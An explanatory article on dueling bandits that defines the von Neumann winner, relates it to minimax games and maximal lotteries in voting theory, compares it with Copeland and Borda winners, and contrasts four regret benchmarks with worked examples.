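# The von Neumann winner in dueling bandits: learning from comparisons when no single option beats all others

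## Learning from pairwise comparisons, and why a best option may not exist

A dueling bandit is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning that deals with decisions made one after another while information is still coming in. The learner repeatedly picks two options, such as search engines, recipes or product designs, and sees only which one wins, not how good either is. Most research on the problem assumes that one option beats all the others and tries to find it. But preferences can be circular. If the only options are A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then no option beats all the others. There is still a randomised choice that beats or ties every option on average. It is called the von Neumann winner, and its mathematics comes from the theory of two-player games.

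### Regret when options pay rewards

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine. In the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem a learner faces K options, plays one of them in each of T rounds and receives a noisy numerical reward. Every option a has an average reward μ(a), which the learner does not know. The learner has to divide its rounds between options that have paid well so far and options that it has tried too seldom to judge. Its regret is the reward it missed by not playing the best option from the start:

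R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)),

where μ* is the highest average reward and aₜ is the option played in round t. If the best option pays 0.6 on average and the learner spent 200 of 1,000 rounds on one that pays 0.5, its regret is 200 × 0.1 = 20.

The most important property of regret is how it grows with the number of rounds, T. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Growth as log T is very slow, because doubling T adds only a fixed amount of regret.

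Duels provide no reward to put into this sum. The learner chooses both sides of every duel, and every duel has exactly one winner, so the total number of wins after T rounds is T whatever the learner does. A win also can't serve as a reward for the option that won, because a win over a weak opponent means less than a win over a strong one. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey of the field by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), adds that average rewards automatically put the options in order, whereas pairwise preferences need not contain any order.

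### The protocol, and where the duels come from

The standard formulation dates from 2009 and is due to Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their leading example is a search engine newly installed on a company's internal network. It comes with K built-in ranking methods, and the operator wants to find out which suits this company's documents and staff. Each round has three steps:

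1. The learner picks two options, a and b. They may be the same option twice.
2. The two options duel. Option a wins with a fixed probability that depends only on the pair, independently of all earlier rounds.
3. The learner sees which option won, and nothing else.

In web search, the duel takes place within a single page of results. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, describe team-draft interleaving, which combines two rankings the way two captains pick teams. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first. That ranking contributes its top result, and the other then contributes its highest result not yet on the list. Each later pair of results is added the same way, with a new coin toss. Suppose ranking A lists documents 1, 2, 3, 4 and ranking B lists 2, 5, 1, 6. If A wins the first toss and B the second, the user sees 1, 2, 5, 3,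 where 1 and 3 count for A and 2 and 5 for B. The ranking with more clicked documents wins the duel. If the user clicks 2 and 5, B wins. Clicks on 1 and 5 produce a tie, which the experimenters discard.

Learning from comparisons is worthwhile because the absolute signals are poor. Radlinski and Craswell cite earlier work in which time to first click, click position and the share of abandoned searches failed to track ranking quality reliably, while interleaving found the better ranking quickly. Interleaving also needs far less traffic than an A/B test, which shows each version to a separate group of users. Bi, Li and colleagues, who work on Amazon's search, put the advantage reported in the literature at 10 to 100 times in *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (2023).

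### The preference matrix

The preference matrix P contains a margin for each pair of options. The margin P(a,b) is the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. It lies between −1 and 1, with P(b,a) = −P(a,b) and P(a,a) = 0. Option a beats b with probability (1 + P(a,b))/2, so a margin of 0.10 means a 55% chance of winning. Many papers instead use the win probability minus one half, which is P(a,b)/2, so their formulas differ from those below by factors of two.

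A real example comes from Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, who estimated the preferences among six retrieval functions from interleaving experiments. The functions ran on the full-text search of the arXiv preprint server. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, reprint the matrix with one inconsistent pair of entries repaired. Written as margins of the row over the column, it reads:

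| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |

Function 1 beats every other function in this matrix, so it is the best option. Function 3 beats 4 by 0.08 and 4 beats 5 by 0.08, but 3 beats 5 by only 0.02. If each function had a hidden quality score and the margin grew with the difference in scores, 3 would beat 5 by more than it beats 4. So, as far as the estimates can be trusted, a single scale of quality does not explain the preferences, even though there is a best option.

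### What a learner can achieve when one option beats all others

An option that beats every other option with probability above one half is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied elections. There can be at most one, which we call c. It supplies the missing benchmark, since we can measure how badly the learner's choices would lose to it. If the learner duels a against b, the regret of the round is the average of the two margins, (P(c,a) + P(c,b))/2. Both options count because the user sees results from both. The regret is zero only when the learner plays c against itself, which gives it no new information. This is the most common definition of regret.

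The best possible growth is log T, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the learner tests for a while and then commits to one option. A wrong commitment can cost an amount proportional to T, so the chance of error has to be about 1/T. To tell a coin with margin P(c,i) from a fair one at that level of confidence takes on the order of log T / P(c,i)² tosses. Each duel between c and a weaker option i costs P(c,i)/2. Multiplying the two gives a cost of order log T / P(c,i) for discarding i, and adding up over all the losing options gives

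R(T) of order Σᵢ log T / P(c,i).

Close contests are the expensive ones: each duel costs little, but the learner needs very many of them.

Komiyama and colleagues turned this reasoning into an exact lower bound on regret. To rule out option i, an algorithm that does well on every matrix with a Condorcet winner must duel it often enough against options that beat it, and it may choose the opponent that adds the least regret. That opponent need not be the Condorcet winner c. In their toy example, c beats each of three other options by 0.2, while those three beat one another in a cycle by 0.8. Ruling out one of the three through duels with c adds about 5 log T to the regret, while using the option that beats it by 0.8 adds about 0.54 log T, even though neither option in those duels is the winner. Such a large reduction is rare in real data, and for the six retrieval functions c is always the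 opponent that adds the least regret.

Early algorithms achieved log T regret only under strong conditions. Yue and colleagues assumed a complete ranking of the options, with margins that never shrink as options get further apart in the ranking. The six retrieval functions violate this condition. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) introduced RUCB, an algorithm that requires only a Condorcet winner and does not need T to be specified in advance. RUCB keeps an optimistic estimate of every win probability. It chooses as champion an option whose optimistic estimates are all at least one half, then duels the champion against the option with the highest optimistic estimate of beating it.

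The regret of Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm matches their lower bound, including the constant, as T goes to infinity, but the guarantee has large additional terms that matter at realistic values of T. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, gave the first bound of order Σᵢ log T / P(c,i) without such terms. For the six retrieval functions over a million rounds, their bound limits expected regret to at most about 11,400, compared with 120,000 for picking pairs at random. The leading term is still about sixteen times the asymptotic lower bound, so the best constant at finite T remains unknown. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, extended the result to contests among m options in which the learner sees only the overall winner. They fill the m places with copies of two options, which reduces the contest to a duel, and the bound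 has the same order for every m.

Other recent work counts rounds or duels instead of adding up margins. In *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, Wang and Ding (2026) find the winner through knockout tournaments on ever larger groups of options. Cycles among the losers don't matter, because only the matches that involve c have to be decided correctly. Afterwards the learner keeps its current favourite on one side of the duel and tests challengers on the other. For margins of a fixed size, the expected number of rounds in which c is on neither side then stays bounded however many rounds are played, and is proportional to K. With a different second stage, the number of rounds in which the duel is not c against itself grows as K log T. Both guarantees assume that no two options tie exactly.

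Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, ask how many duels it takes to identify the Condorcet winner c with a given confidence. A learner can prove that c is the winner by showing either that c beats every other option or that every other option loses to at least one option. When c is nearly tied with some option, the second method can need fewer duels by an arbitrarily large factor, as long as the learner can find the heavy defeats without too much searching. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of duels match up to logarithmic factors. They also observe that most existing work on dueling bandits assumes a Condorcet winner exists.

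### How sensible voters produce a cycle

Nothing in the protocol guarantees one. Take three users and three rankings, A, B and C. Each user has a perfectly consistent order of preference:

- User 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- User 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- User 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each of these preferences wins by two votes to one. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, although no individual user's preferences are. If a randomly chosen user judges each duel, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The preference matrix has P(A,B) = P(B,C) = P(C,A) = 1/3, and every option loses to another. More data would only confirm the cycle, because it does not come from measurement error.

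The methods of the previous section then no longer work as intended. If A serves as the benchmark, a learner that plays C against itself in every round has a regret of −T/3, which would mean it did better than the benchmark. Once RUCB's estimates are accurate, no option passes its test for champion, so the algorithm falls back on picking a champion at random.

The evidence on whether cycles matter in practice is mixed. Bi and colleagues ran all 45 pairings of ten ranking systems at Amazon and found no cycle. But their cautious statistical test could not distinguish five of the ten systems from one another, so it could have missed a cycle of small margins among those five. Akash and colleagues cite a public search dataset that has no Condorcet winner.

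### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar cycle of three, and game theory has a complete answer to how to play it. Two players choose at the same time, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player always picks the same move, an opponent who notices can win every round. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 cannot be exploited in this way, because the average payoff is 0 against every move. Against rock, for example, it is (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.

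Such a probability distribution over moves is a mixed strategy, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one move. If the first player uses the mixed strategy p and the second uses q, the first player's expected payoff is

P(p,q) = Σₐ Σ_b p(a) q(b) P(a,b),

where P(a,b) is now the first player's payoff when the moves are a and b. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium has both players mixing equally.

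It might seem to matter who has to reveal a strategy first. With pure strategies it matters a great deal, since whoever shows a move first in rock-paper-scissors loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that with mixed strategies the disadvantage disappears in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves:

max_p min_q P(p,q) = min_q max_p P(p,q).

The left side is the case where the first player announces p and the second then chooses the most harmful reply. The right side reverses the order. The equality of the two sides is the minimax theorem, and the number they share is the value of the game. A strategy that guarantees this value is called optimal, and a pair of optimal strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium.

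The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0 because both players have the same moves. If a rule forbids the second player to play rock, the value rises to 1/3. The first player can secure an average of 1/3 by playing scissors two-thirds of the time and rock otherwise, and the second player can hold the first to that average by playing paper one-third of the time and scissors otherwise.

A preference matrix is a payoff table of the same kind. Each player names an option, and the payoff is the margin by which the first player's option beats the second's. The three users' cycle is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1/3 instead of 1, so the optimal strategy is again to choose A, B or C with equal probability. Each option on its own loses to another, but this lottery ties with all three, and it is the von Neumann winner of the cycle.

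## The von Neumann winner: definition, existence and rivals

Equal weights solve the three users' cycle only because its three margins are equal. Other preference matrices call for other weights, and often for no weight at all on most of the options. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave the general definition and the name. A von Neumann winner is a mixed strategy w such that

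Σₐ w(a) P(a,b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

The left side is the average margin by which an option drawn from w beats b, so the drawn option beats any b with probability at least one half. The guarantee also holds against an opponent who randomises, because an average of nonnegative margins is nonnegative.

### Why there is always a winner

The proof uses nothing about preferences except that P(b,a) = −P(a,b). Take any mixed strategy p and play it against itself. In the sum P(p,p), the term for the pair (a,b) cancels the term for (b,a), so P(p,p) = 0. The rest takes three steps:

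1. A player who announces p first cannot secure more than 0, because the opponent can reply with p. So max_p min_q P(p,q) ≤ 0.
2. A player who replies to an announced q can always copy it and get 0. So min_q max_p P(p,q) ≥ 0.
3. By the minimax theorem the two quantities are equal, so both are 0.

The value of the game is therefore zero. An optimal strategy w guarantees at least this value, so P(w,b) ≥ 0 for every b, and w is a von Neumann winner by the definition above. Hence every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner, and the von Neumann winners are exactly the optimal strategies. When the matrix is known, linear programming finds one in time polynomial in K.

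If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner. Every other option loses to it, so a lottery that gave any weight to another option would lose to it too. For the six retrieval functions, the von Neumann winner is function 1.

The von Neumann winner w ties exactly with every option in its support, the set of options to which it gives positive probability. The margin P(w,w) is zero, and it is the average of the margins P(w,b) weighted by w(b). None of these margins is negative, so every margin with positive weight must be zero. Therefore w can beat only options outside its support.

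### A cycle with unequal margins

Suppose that option 1 beats option 2 by a margin a, option 2 beats option 3 by b, and option 3 beats option 1 by c. (The letters stand for margins here, not options.) The winner cannot leave any option out. Without option 3, for example, it would have to put everything on option 1, which loses to option 3. So it ties with all three:

- against option 1: c·w(3) = a·w(2)
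- against option 2: a·w(1) = b·w(3)
- against option 3: b·w(2) = c·w(1)

The only probabilities that satisfy these equations are

w = (b, c, a)/(a + b + c).

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin of the duel between the other two. With margins a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the von Neumann winner assigns probability 1/3 to option 1, 1/2 to option 2 and 1/6 to option 3.

The formula has the odd consequence that an option's weight can fall when the option improves. If a rises from 0.2 to 0.6, option 1 beats option 2 in 80% of duels instead of 60%. If the other duels stay the same, the winner becomes (1/4, 3/8, 3/8), and option 1's weight falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

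This is because option 1 has also become a stronger opponent. An opponent who always plays option 1 against the old weights would now gain 0.6 half of the time and lose 0.6 a sixth of the time, for an average gain of 0.2. The lottery therefore needs more weight on option 3, the only option that beats option 1. That extra weight comes from options 1 and 2 in proportion to their old weights, because the duels against option 3 determine the ratio between them and have not changed.

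In an election this would be a defect, since voters could reduce an option's chances by ranking it higher. *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, a set of lecture slides by Brandt, compares voting methods on eleven known paradoxes. The lottery avoids ten of them outright, and its entry for the other, the "additional support" paradox, is in brackets. The behaviour matters less for a learner, because the definition only requires that w does not lose, which holds before and after the change. But the weights cannot serve as quality scores. And if option 1 were a ranking method whose developer was paid in proportion to its weight, the developer would have a reason not to improve it against option 2. Improving option 1 against option 3 does increase its weight, because c shrinks, and once option 1 beats option 3 it receives all the weight.

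### Maximal lotteries and the axioms behind them

Voting theorists knew the von Neumann winner long before 2015 as the maximal lottery. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalence. If a randomly chosen voter judges each duel, the margin P(a,b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a.

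The French mathematician Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently developed it as a lottery that society likes at least as much as every other lottery. This lottery never selects an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists rediscovered the idea in the following decades.

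Kreweras's version used only which option wins each duel, not by how much. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (2018), compare it with the version that uses the margins. Without the margins, every three-option cycle gets equal weights, which removes the odd consequence above but also the guarantee. With margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the equal lottery loses to option 2 and to option 3 by about 0.07 each. Kreweras's version would also be harder to learn, because the whole lottery could depend on who wins a nearly tied duel, and such duels take the most rounds to decide. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker also prove that only the version that uses the margins unchanged never picks a lottery when another would be at least as good for every voter and better for some.

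The strongest case for maximal lotteries is a theorem in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). It imposes two conditions on rules that turn voters' rankings into a lottery, or a set of lotteries if there are ties.

Population-consistency requires that if a rule selects the same lottery for two separate groups of voters, it also selects that lottery for the two groups together. Suppose that w is a von Neumann winner among a search engine's office users and also among its home users. The margins for all users are a weighted average of the margins for the two groups. Since w has a margin of at least zero against every option in each group, its margins among all users are also at least zero, so w is a von Neumann winner for the combined group.

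Composition-consistency concerns variants of an option. Suppose option 2 in the cycle above comes in two versions, 2 and 2′, which every voter ranks next to each other. The condition requires that options 1 and 3 keep their weights of 1/3 and 1/6, and that 2 and 2′ share the remaining 1/2 in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. For the von Neumann winner, 2 gets the whole 1/2 if it beats 2′, and any split is allowed if they tie. A weaker condition, cloning-consistency, requires only that the other options keep their weights.

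Maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. This theorem bears on an eighteenth-century argument between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured adding up points for each option's place in the voters' rankings. Population-consistency is characteristic of point systems like Borda's. Maximal lotteries combine it with always electing the Condorcet winner when there is one, which no rule without lotteries can do.

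Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, carry the theorem over to electorates with a finite number of voters and examine its background assumptions. One is that whenever a rule leaves several lotteries tied, one additional voter can break the tie. Without this assumption, the useless rule that permits every lottery would pass both tests. Another is that the supply of possible options is unlimited. For finite supplies, they construct other rules that pass both tests. It is still open whether the theorem needs the assumption that copying the whole electorate changes nothing. They also prove a second version, for rules that need only rational probabilities, in which cloning-consistency and a mild Condorcet condition replace composition-consistency.

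The theorem is about voters with complete rankings, and clicks on search results need not come from such voters. The definition of w still works, because it uses only the margins. For dueling bandits, the theorem gives a reason to choose this winner over others, because it shows that this winner behaves sensibly when user groups merge and when the list of options contains near-duplicates.

### Copeland and Borda winners

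Two other generalisations of the Condorcet winner have the advantage of selecting a single option, except when there are ties. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. The Borda winner is the option most likely to beat an opponent drawn uniformly at random, or equivalently the one whose row in the preference matrix has the largest sum.

In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues chose the Copeland winner as a simple extension of the Condorcet winner that always exists, but they thought it difficult to argue that any one definition is superior to all the others.

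Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix of five options on which the definitions disagree. The last two columns show how many options each one beats, and how often it wins against an opponent drawn from all five, itself included:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Options beaten | Wins against a random option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.95 | 2 | 45.5% |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 2 | 53.0% |
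| 3 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 2 | 53.0% |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 54.0% |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1 | 44.5% |

Option 4 is both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner, but the von Neumann winner gives it no weight. Options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle with equal margins of 0.5, so the equal lottery over them ties with each one. Its average margin is (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.03, against option 4 and (−0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.02, against option 5. No option beats this lottery on average, but option 1 beats option 4 in 75% of duels.

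Both results are correct because the definitions use different criteria. If opponents arrive at random, option 4 is the better choice, since it wins 54% of the time and the lottery only 50.5%. The lottery protects against the worst opponent, but in this example its win rate against the average opponent is 3.5 percentage points lower.

The Borda winner depends heavily on which other options are included. If an exact copy of option 1 is added to the matrix, option 4, which loses to option 1, gets a negative row sum. Option 3, which beats option 1, moves into first place, even though the copy adds no information about options 3 and 4. The only change to the von Neumann winner is that the two copies split option 1's share of 1/3.

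Dudík and colleagues make the same point about the Copeland winner with a different example. Three options beat all of K others. Among the three, the first always beats the second, the second always beats the third, and the third always beats the first. Each beats K + 1 options, so all three are Copeland winners, and the von Neumann winner mixes them equally. If the first option is duplicated, the third beats both copies and so beats K + 2 options, which makes it the only Copeland winner. Counting ties as wins, or subtracting losses from wins, gives other results, but the second option is no longer a winner under any of these conventions. Duplicates are a practical concern because a large collection of decision rules may contain many that behave identically.

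Borda's method can also fail to choose a Condorcet winner. In an example from Brandt (2017), *Rolling the Dice*, three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. Option A beats both others by three votes to two, but B beats C unanimously, and this large margin over a weak option makes B the Borda winner. Defenders of Borda would reply that B is the better compromise, since two of the five voters put A last.

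Another rival, random dictatorship, picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favourite, which in Brandt's example gives A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that it is the only rule under which voters never gain by misreporting their preferences and no option is chosen if all voters prefer the same other option to it. Maximal lotteries can sometimes be manipulated. According to Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, nobody can manipulate them when there is a Condorcet winner, if voters compare two lotteries by which is more likely to give them the outcome they prefer. When there is no Condorcet winner, not even a tied one, and every possible ranking occurs among the voters, somebody can always manipulate them.

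*Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) studies rules that choose between two options in proportion to their votes. If 60% prefer A to B, such a rule selects A with probability 0.6. This gives minorities a chance, but the resulting lottery loses to A by a margin of 0.08, so it is not a von Neumann winner. With two options and no tie, the von Neumann winner is the majority's choice.

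### How many options the winner uses

A lottery over dozens of options would be awkward to learn and to run. To see what happens in practice, Dudík and colleagues took 136 search rankers from a Microsoft dataset and compared them by interleaving, with clicks simulated to imitate a user who wants general information about a broad topic. They then drew random subsets of the rankers and computed the winners of each subset's matrix.

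The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the number of rankers grew, but the supports of the von Neumann winners stayed small. They almost always contained either one option or three. Of more than a million matrices, fewer than 0.03% had a support of five, and none had a larger one. Algorithms can exploit these small supports to learn faster.

Cases like the five-option matrix above were rare in the same data. In over 99.9% of the samples, the support of the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner. This evidence is limited because the clicks came from a model and all the rankers came from one dataset.

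In elections, cycles may occur but are probably not widespread, according to a review of 37 empirical studies cited by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig. They also cite a simulation with 15 voters, in which a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with fifty. Here too, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found that large supports are also uncommon in simulated elections, with an average support of fewer than four options when there were up to 21 to choose from.

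The supports had odd sizes (1, 3 and 5) because a unique von Neumann winner always has an odd number of options in its support. Brandl (2016) gives a short proof in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

Restrict the preference matrix to the s options in the support, and call the smaller matrix M. Since w ties with each of these options, the weights solve s equations of the form "average margin equals zero". Non-zero solutions exist only if the determinant of M is zero. Flipping the sign of every entry of M gives its transpose, which has the same determinant, and it also multiplies the determinant by (−1)ˢ. So

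det M = (−1)ˢ det M.

If s is odd, the determinant equals its own negative and must be zero, whatever the margins are. If s is even, the equation places no restriction on the determinant, and it is zero only by coincidence. With two options, the coincidence is an exact tie. With four, it is that

P(1,2)P(3,4) − P(1,3)P(2,4) + P(1,4)P(2,3) = 0,

and the slightest change in one margin normally destroys it.

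Even when the coincidence occurs, the winner is not unique. A matrix like M always has even rank, so for even s the solutions form a space of even dimension. This space contains w, so it has at least two dimensions, and the weights can move in a second direction without breaking any of the ties. If the winner were unique, it would strictly beat every option outside the support, so a small enough move would keep those margins above zero and all the weights positive. The result would be another von Neumann winner, which contradicts uniqueness.

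This explains why supports are odd but not why they are small. Brandl also shows that if the margins are random, such as independent draws from normal distributions centred on zero, every set with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the support. With ten options there are 512 such sets, so the support would have one option in about 2% of cases, three in 23%, five in 49%, and seven or nine in 25%. Supports in the search data are much smaller, so the margins between real rankers must have much more structure than random ones, probably because most rankers are just worse than a few good ones.

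### Objections

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig concede that deciding a presidential election by lot would be highly controversial, but they think a lottery is more acceptable for colleagues who decide every day where to have lunch. The guarantee holds only before the draw. In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the lottery selects option 1 a third of the time, and option 1 then loses to option 3 in 80% of duels. If a company has to install one ranking method permanently, the average does not protect it. It might do better to pick option 2, whose worst defeat is the smallest. In a dueling bandit, though, the learner chooses again in every round. Brandt points out that the probabilities can also be shares of something divisible, such as time or money. A search engine could treat them as shares of its traffic.

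A matrix can also have more than one von Neumann winner. If options 1 and 3 tie exactly in the cycle, while a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 as before, then every lottery that gives option 1 at least 2/3 and option 3 the rest meets the definition. Of these winners, option 1 alone beats option 2 by 0.2, whereas the lottery with weights 2/3 and 1/3 only ties with it. The winner is always unique if the number of voters is odd and none of them is indifferent between two options. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig also show that collections of voters with several winners are negligible among all possible collections.

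Near-ties are a more serious problem, because a slight change in the margins can change the winner abruptly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of users. In the first group, option 1 beats options 2 and 3, and option 2 beats option 3, each by 0.6. In the second, the three options form a cycle with margins of 0.6. If the first group makes up 49% of users, the combined preferences still form a cycle, and the formula gives options 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each. If the first group's share rises to 51%, option 1 beats both others and gets all the probability.

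The jump does little harm, at least to the average user. A learner that kept the old lottery after the change would lose to option 1 by a margin of only about 0.012. In general, the old winner's worst margin can fall below zero by at most the largest change in any margin.

The second group, which makes up 49% of the population, is harmed because its users now always get option 1, even though option 3 wins 80% of their duels between the two. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery whose worst result in any group is as good as possible. In this example, that lottery plays option 1 with probability 2/3 and option 2 with probability 1/3, and it wins at least 40% of duels in each group against any opponent. However, it loses to option 1 in the population as a whole.

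A related complaint is that margins reflect how many people prefer an option, not how strongly they prefer it. If 51% of users slightly prefer A to B and 49% strongly prefer B, the von Neumann winner is A with certainty, although B might do more good in total. Research on "distortion" measures how far a voting rule can fall short of the best total outcome because it uses only rankings. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) uses maximal lotteries as one of the two main ingredients of its approach, so they can still be useful by that standard even though they ignore preference strength. Brandt doubts that asking people for numerical strengths would help much, since their answers are likely to be arbitrary. In a dueling bandit, the feedback doesn't record how strongly each user felt about a duel, and switching to a Copeland or Borda winner can't recover this because both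 are computed from the same preference matrix.

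## What regret is measured against: four benchmarks compared

The von Neumann winner w gives the learner a target even when preferences are circular, but measuring how far a learner fell short also requires a formula for regret. Researchers use at least four. If one option beats all the others, three of the four differ by at most a constant factor. When preferences are circular, the same sequence of duels can have zero regret under one formula and the largest possible regret under another.

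### The four formulas

The simplest formula takes the usual definition of regret and puts the lottery w in place of the Condorcet winner. If the learner duels aₜ against bₜ in round t, its regret against the winner is

R_w(T) = Σₜ (P(w,aₜ) + P(w,bₜ))/2,

where P(w,a) is the average margin by which an option drawn from w beats a. No term is negative, because w never loses on average. Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016), in *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, state their results in this form, for matrices with only one von Neumann winner. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, extends the definition to preferences that change from round to round. The benchmark is then the winner of the matrix that results from adding up the outcomes of all rounds, so nobody can compute it until the end.

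External regret doesn't mention w at all. It is the total margin by which the best single option, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the options played:

R_ext(T) = maxₐ Σₜ (P(a,aₜ) + P(a,bₜ))/2.

Dudík and colleagues use a more general version of this formula. It allows the preference matrix to change in every round and compares the learner with rules for choosing options as well as with fixed options.

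Best-response regret comes from Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*. Here the learner draws its pair (aₜ, bₜ) from a probability distribution, and the benchmark is the best reply to that distribution:

R_br(T) = Σₜ max_q E[P(q,aₜ) + P(q,bₜ)]/2,

where E is the average over the learner's draw and q is any mixed strategy. A single option always does as well as the best q, because an average cannot exceed its largest part. This formula differs from external regret in two ways. The reply can change from round to round, and it depends on the learner's probabilities, not on the options that happen to come up. If both sides of the duel use the same mixed strategy p, the round's regret is maxₐ P(a,p). That is half the duality gap, the total amount that two players who both use p could gain by switching to best replies.

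Nash regret belongs to a different situation, in which the learner chooses only aₜ and an opponent chooses bₜ. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, define it for any zero-sum game whose payoffs the learner doesn't know. One of their examples is an advertiser playing against fraudsters who generate fake clicks. If V is the value of the game and rₜ the learner's reward in round t, then

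R_N(T) = T·V − E[Σₜ rₜ].

A preference matrix has V = 0, so the Nash regret is the total expected margin by which the opponent beat the learner. It is negative if the learner did better overall. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) and *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) later used the same measure for this kind of game.

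### How a losing option can have zero regret

Recall that w ties with every option in its support. This is an instance of complementary slackness, a general property of linear programs. The program for w requires P(w,b) ≥ v for every option b and makes v as large as possible, which in a preference game is zero. In the dual program, the opponent's optimal strategy u puts a weight u(b) on the inequality for b. Any inequality with a positive weight must hold exactly, so

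u(b)·P(w,b) = 0 for every option b.

Setting u = w shows that w ties with every option in its own support. If there are several von Neumann winners, each also ties with every option in the others' supports, because u can be any of them.

A learner can therefore pick one option from the winner's support, duel it against itself forever, and have zero regret against the winner. In the five-option matrix of Dudík and colleagues, the von Neumann winner w mixes options 1, 2 and 3 equally. A learner that plays only option 1 for 1,000 rounds has zero regret against w, although option 5 beats option 1 in 97.5% of duels. A learner that plays only option 4, which beats more options than any other, has a regret of about 33 over the same number of rounds. External regret reverses the order, with 950 for option 1 and 500 for option 4.

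Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure regret against different replacements for option 1. The lottery w would have won no more than half of the duels in its place, while option 5 would have won nearly all of them.

When there is more than one von Neumann winner, regret also depends on which one we measure against. In the earlier example with a tie between options 1 and 3, the winners include option 1 alone and the lottery that picks option 1 with probability 2/3 and option 3 with probability 1/3. A learner that always plays option 2 has a regret of 0.2T against option 1 and zero against the lottery. Balsubramani and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming a unique winner.

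### Three ways to play rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors every win has a margin of 1, and w plays each move with probability 1/3. Consider three learners, each of which puts the same move on both sides of every duel. One always plays rock. Another rotates through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order. The last one picks a move uniformly at random in each round. Their regrets after T rounds are:

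| | Against the winner | External | Best-response | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | T | T | 0 |
| Fixed rotation | 0 | 0 or 1 | T | 0 |
| Uniform random play | 0 | about 0.85√T on average | 0 | 0 |

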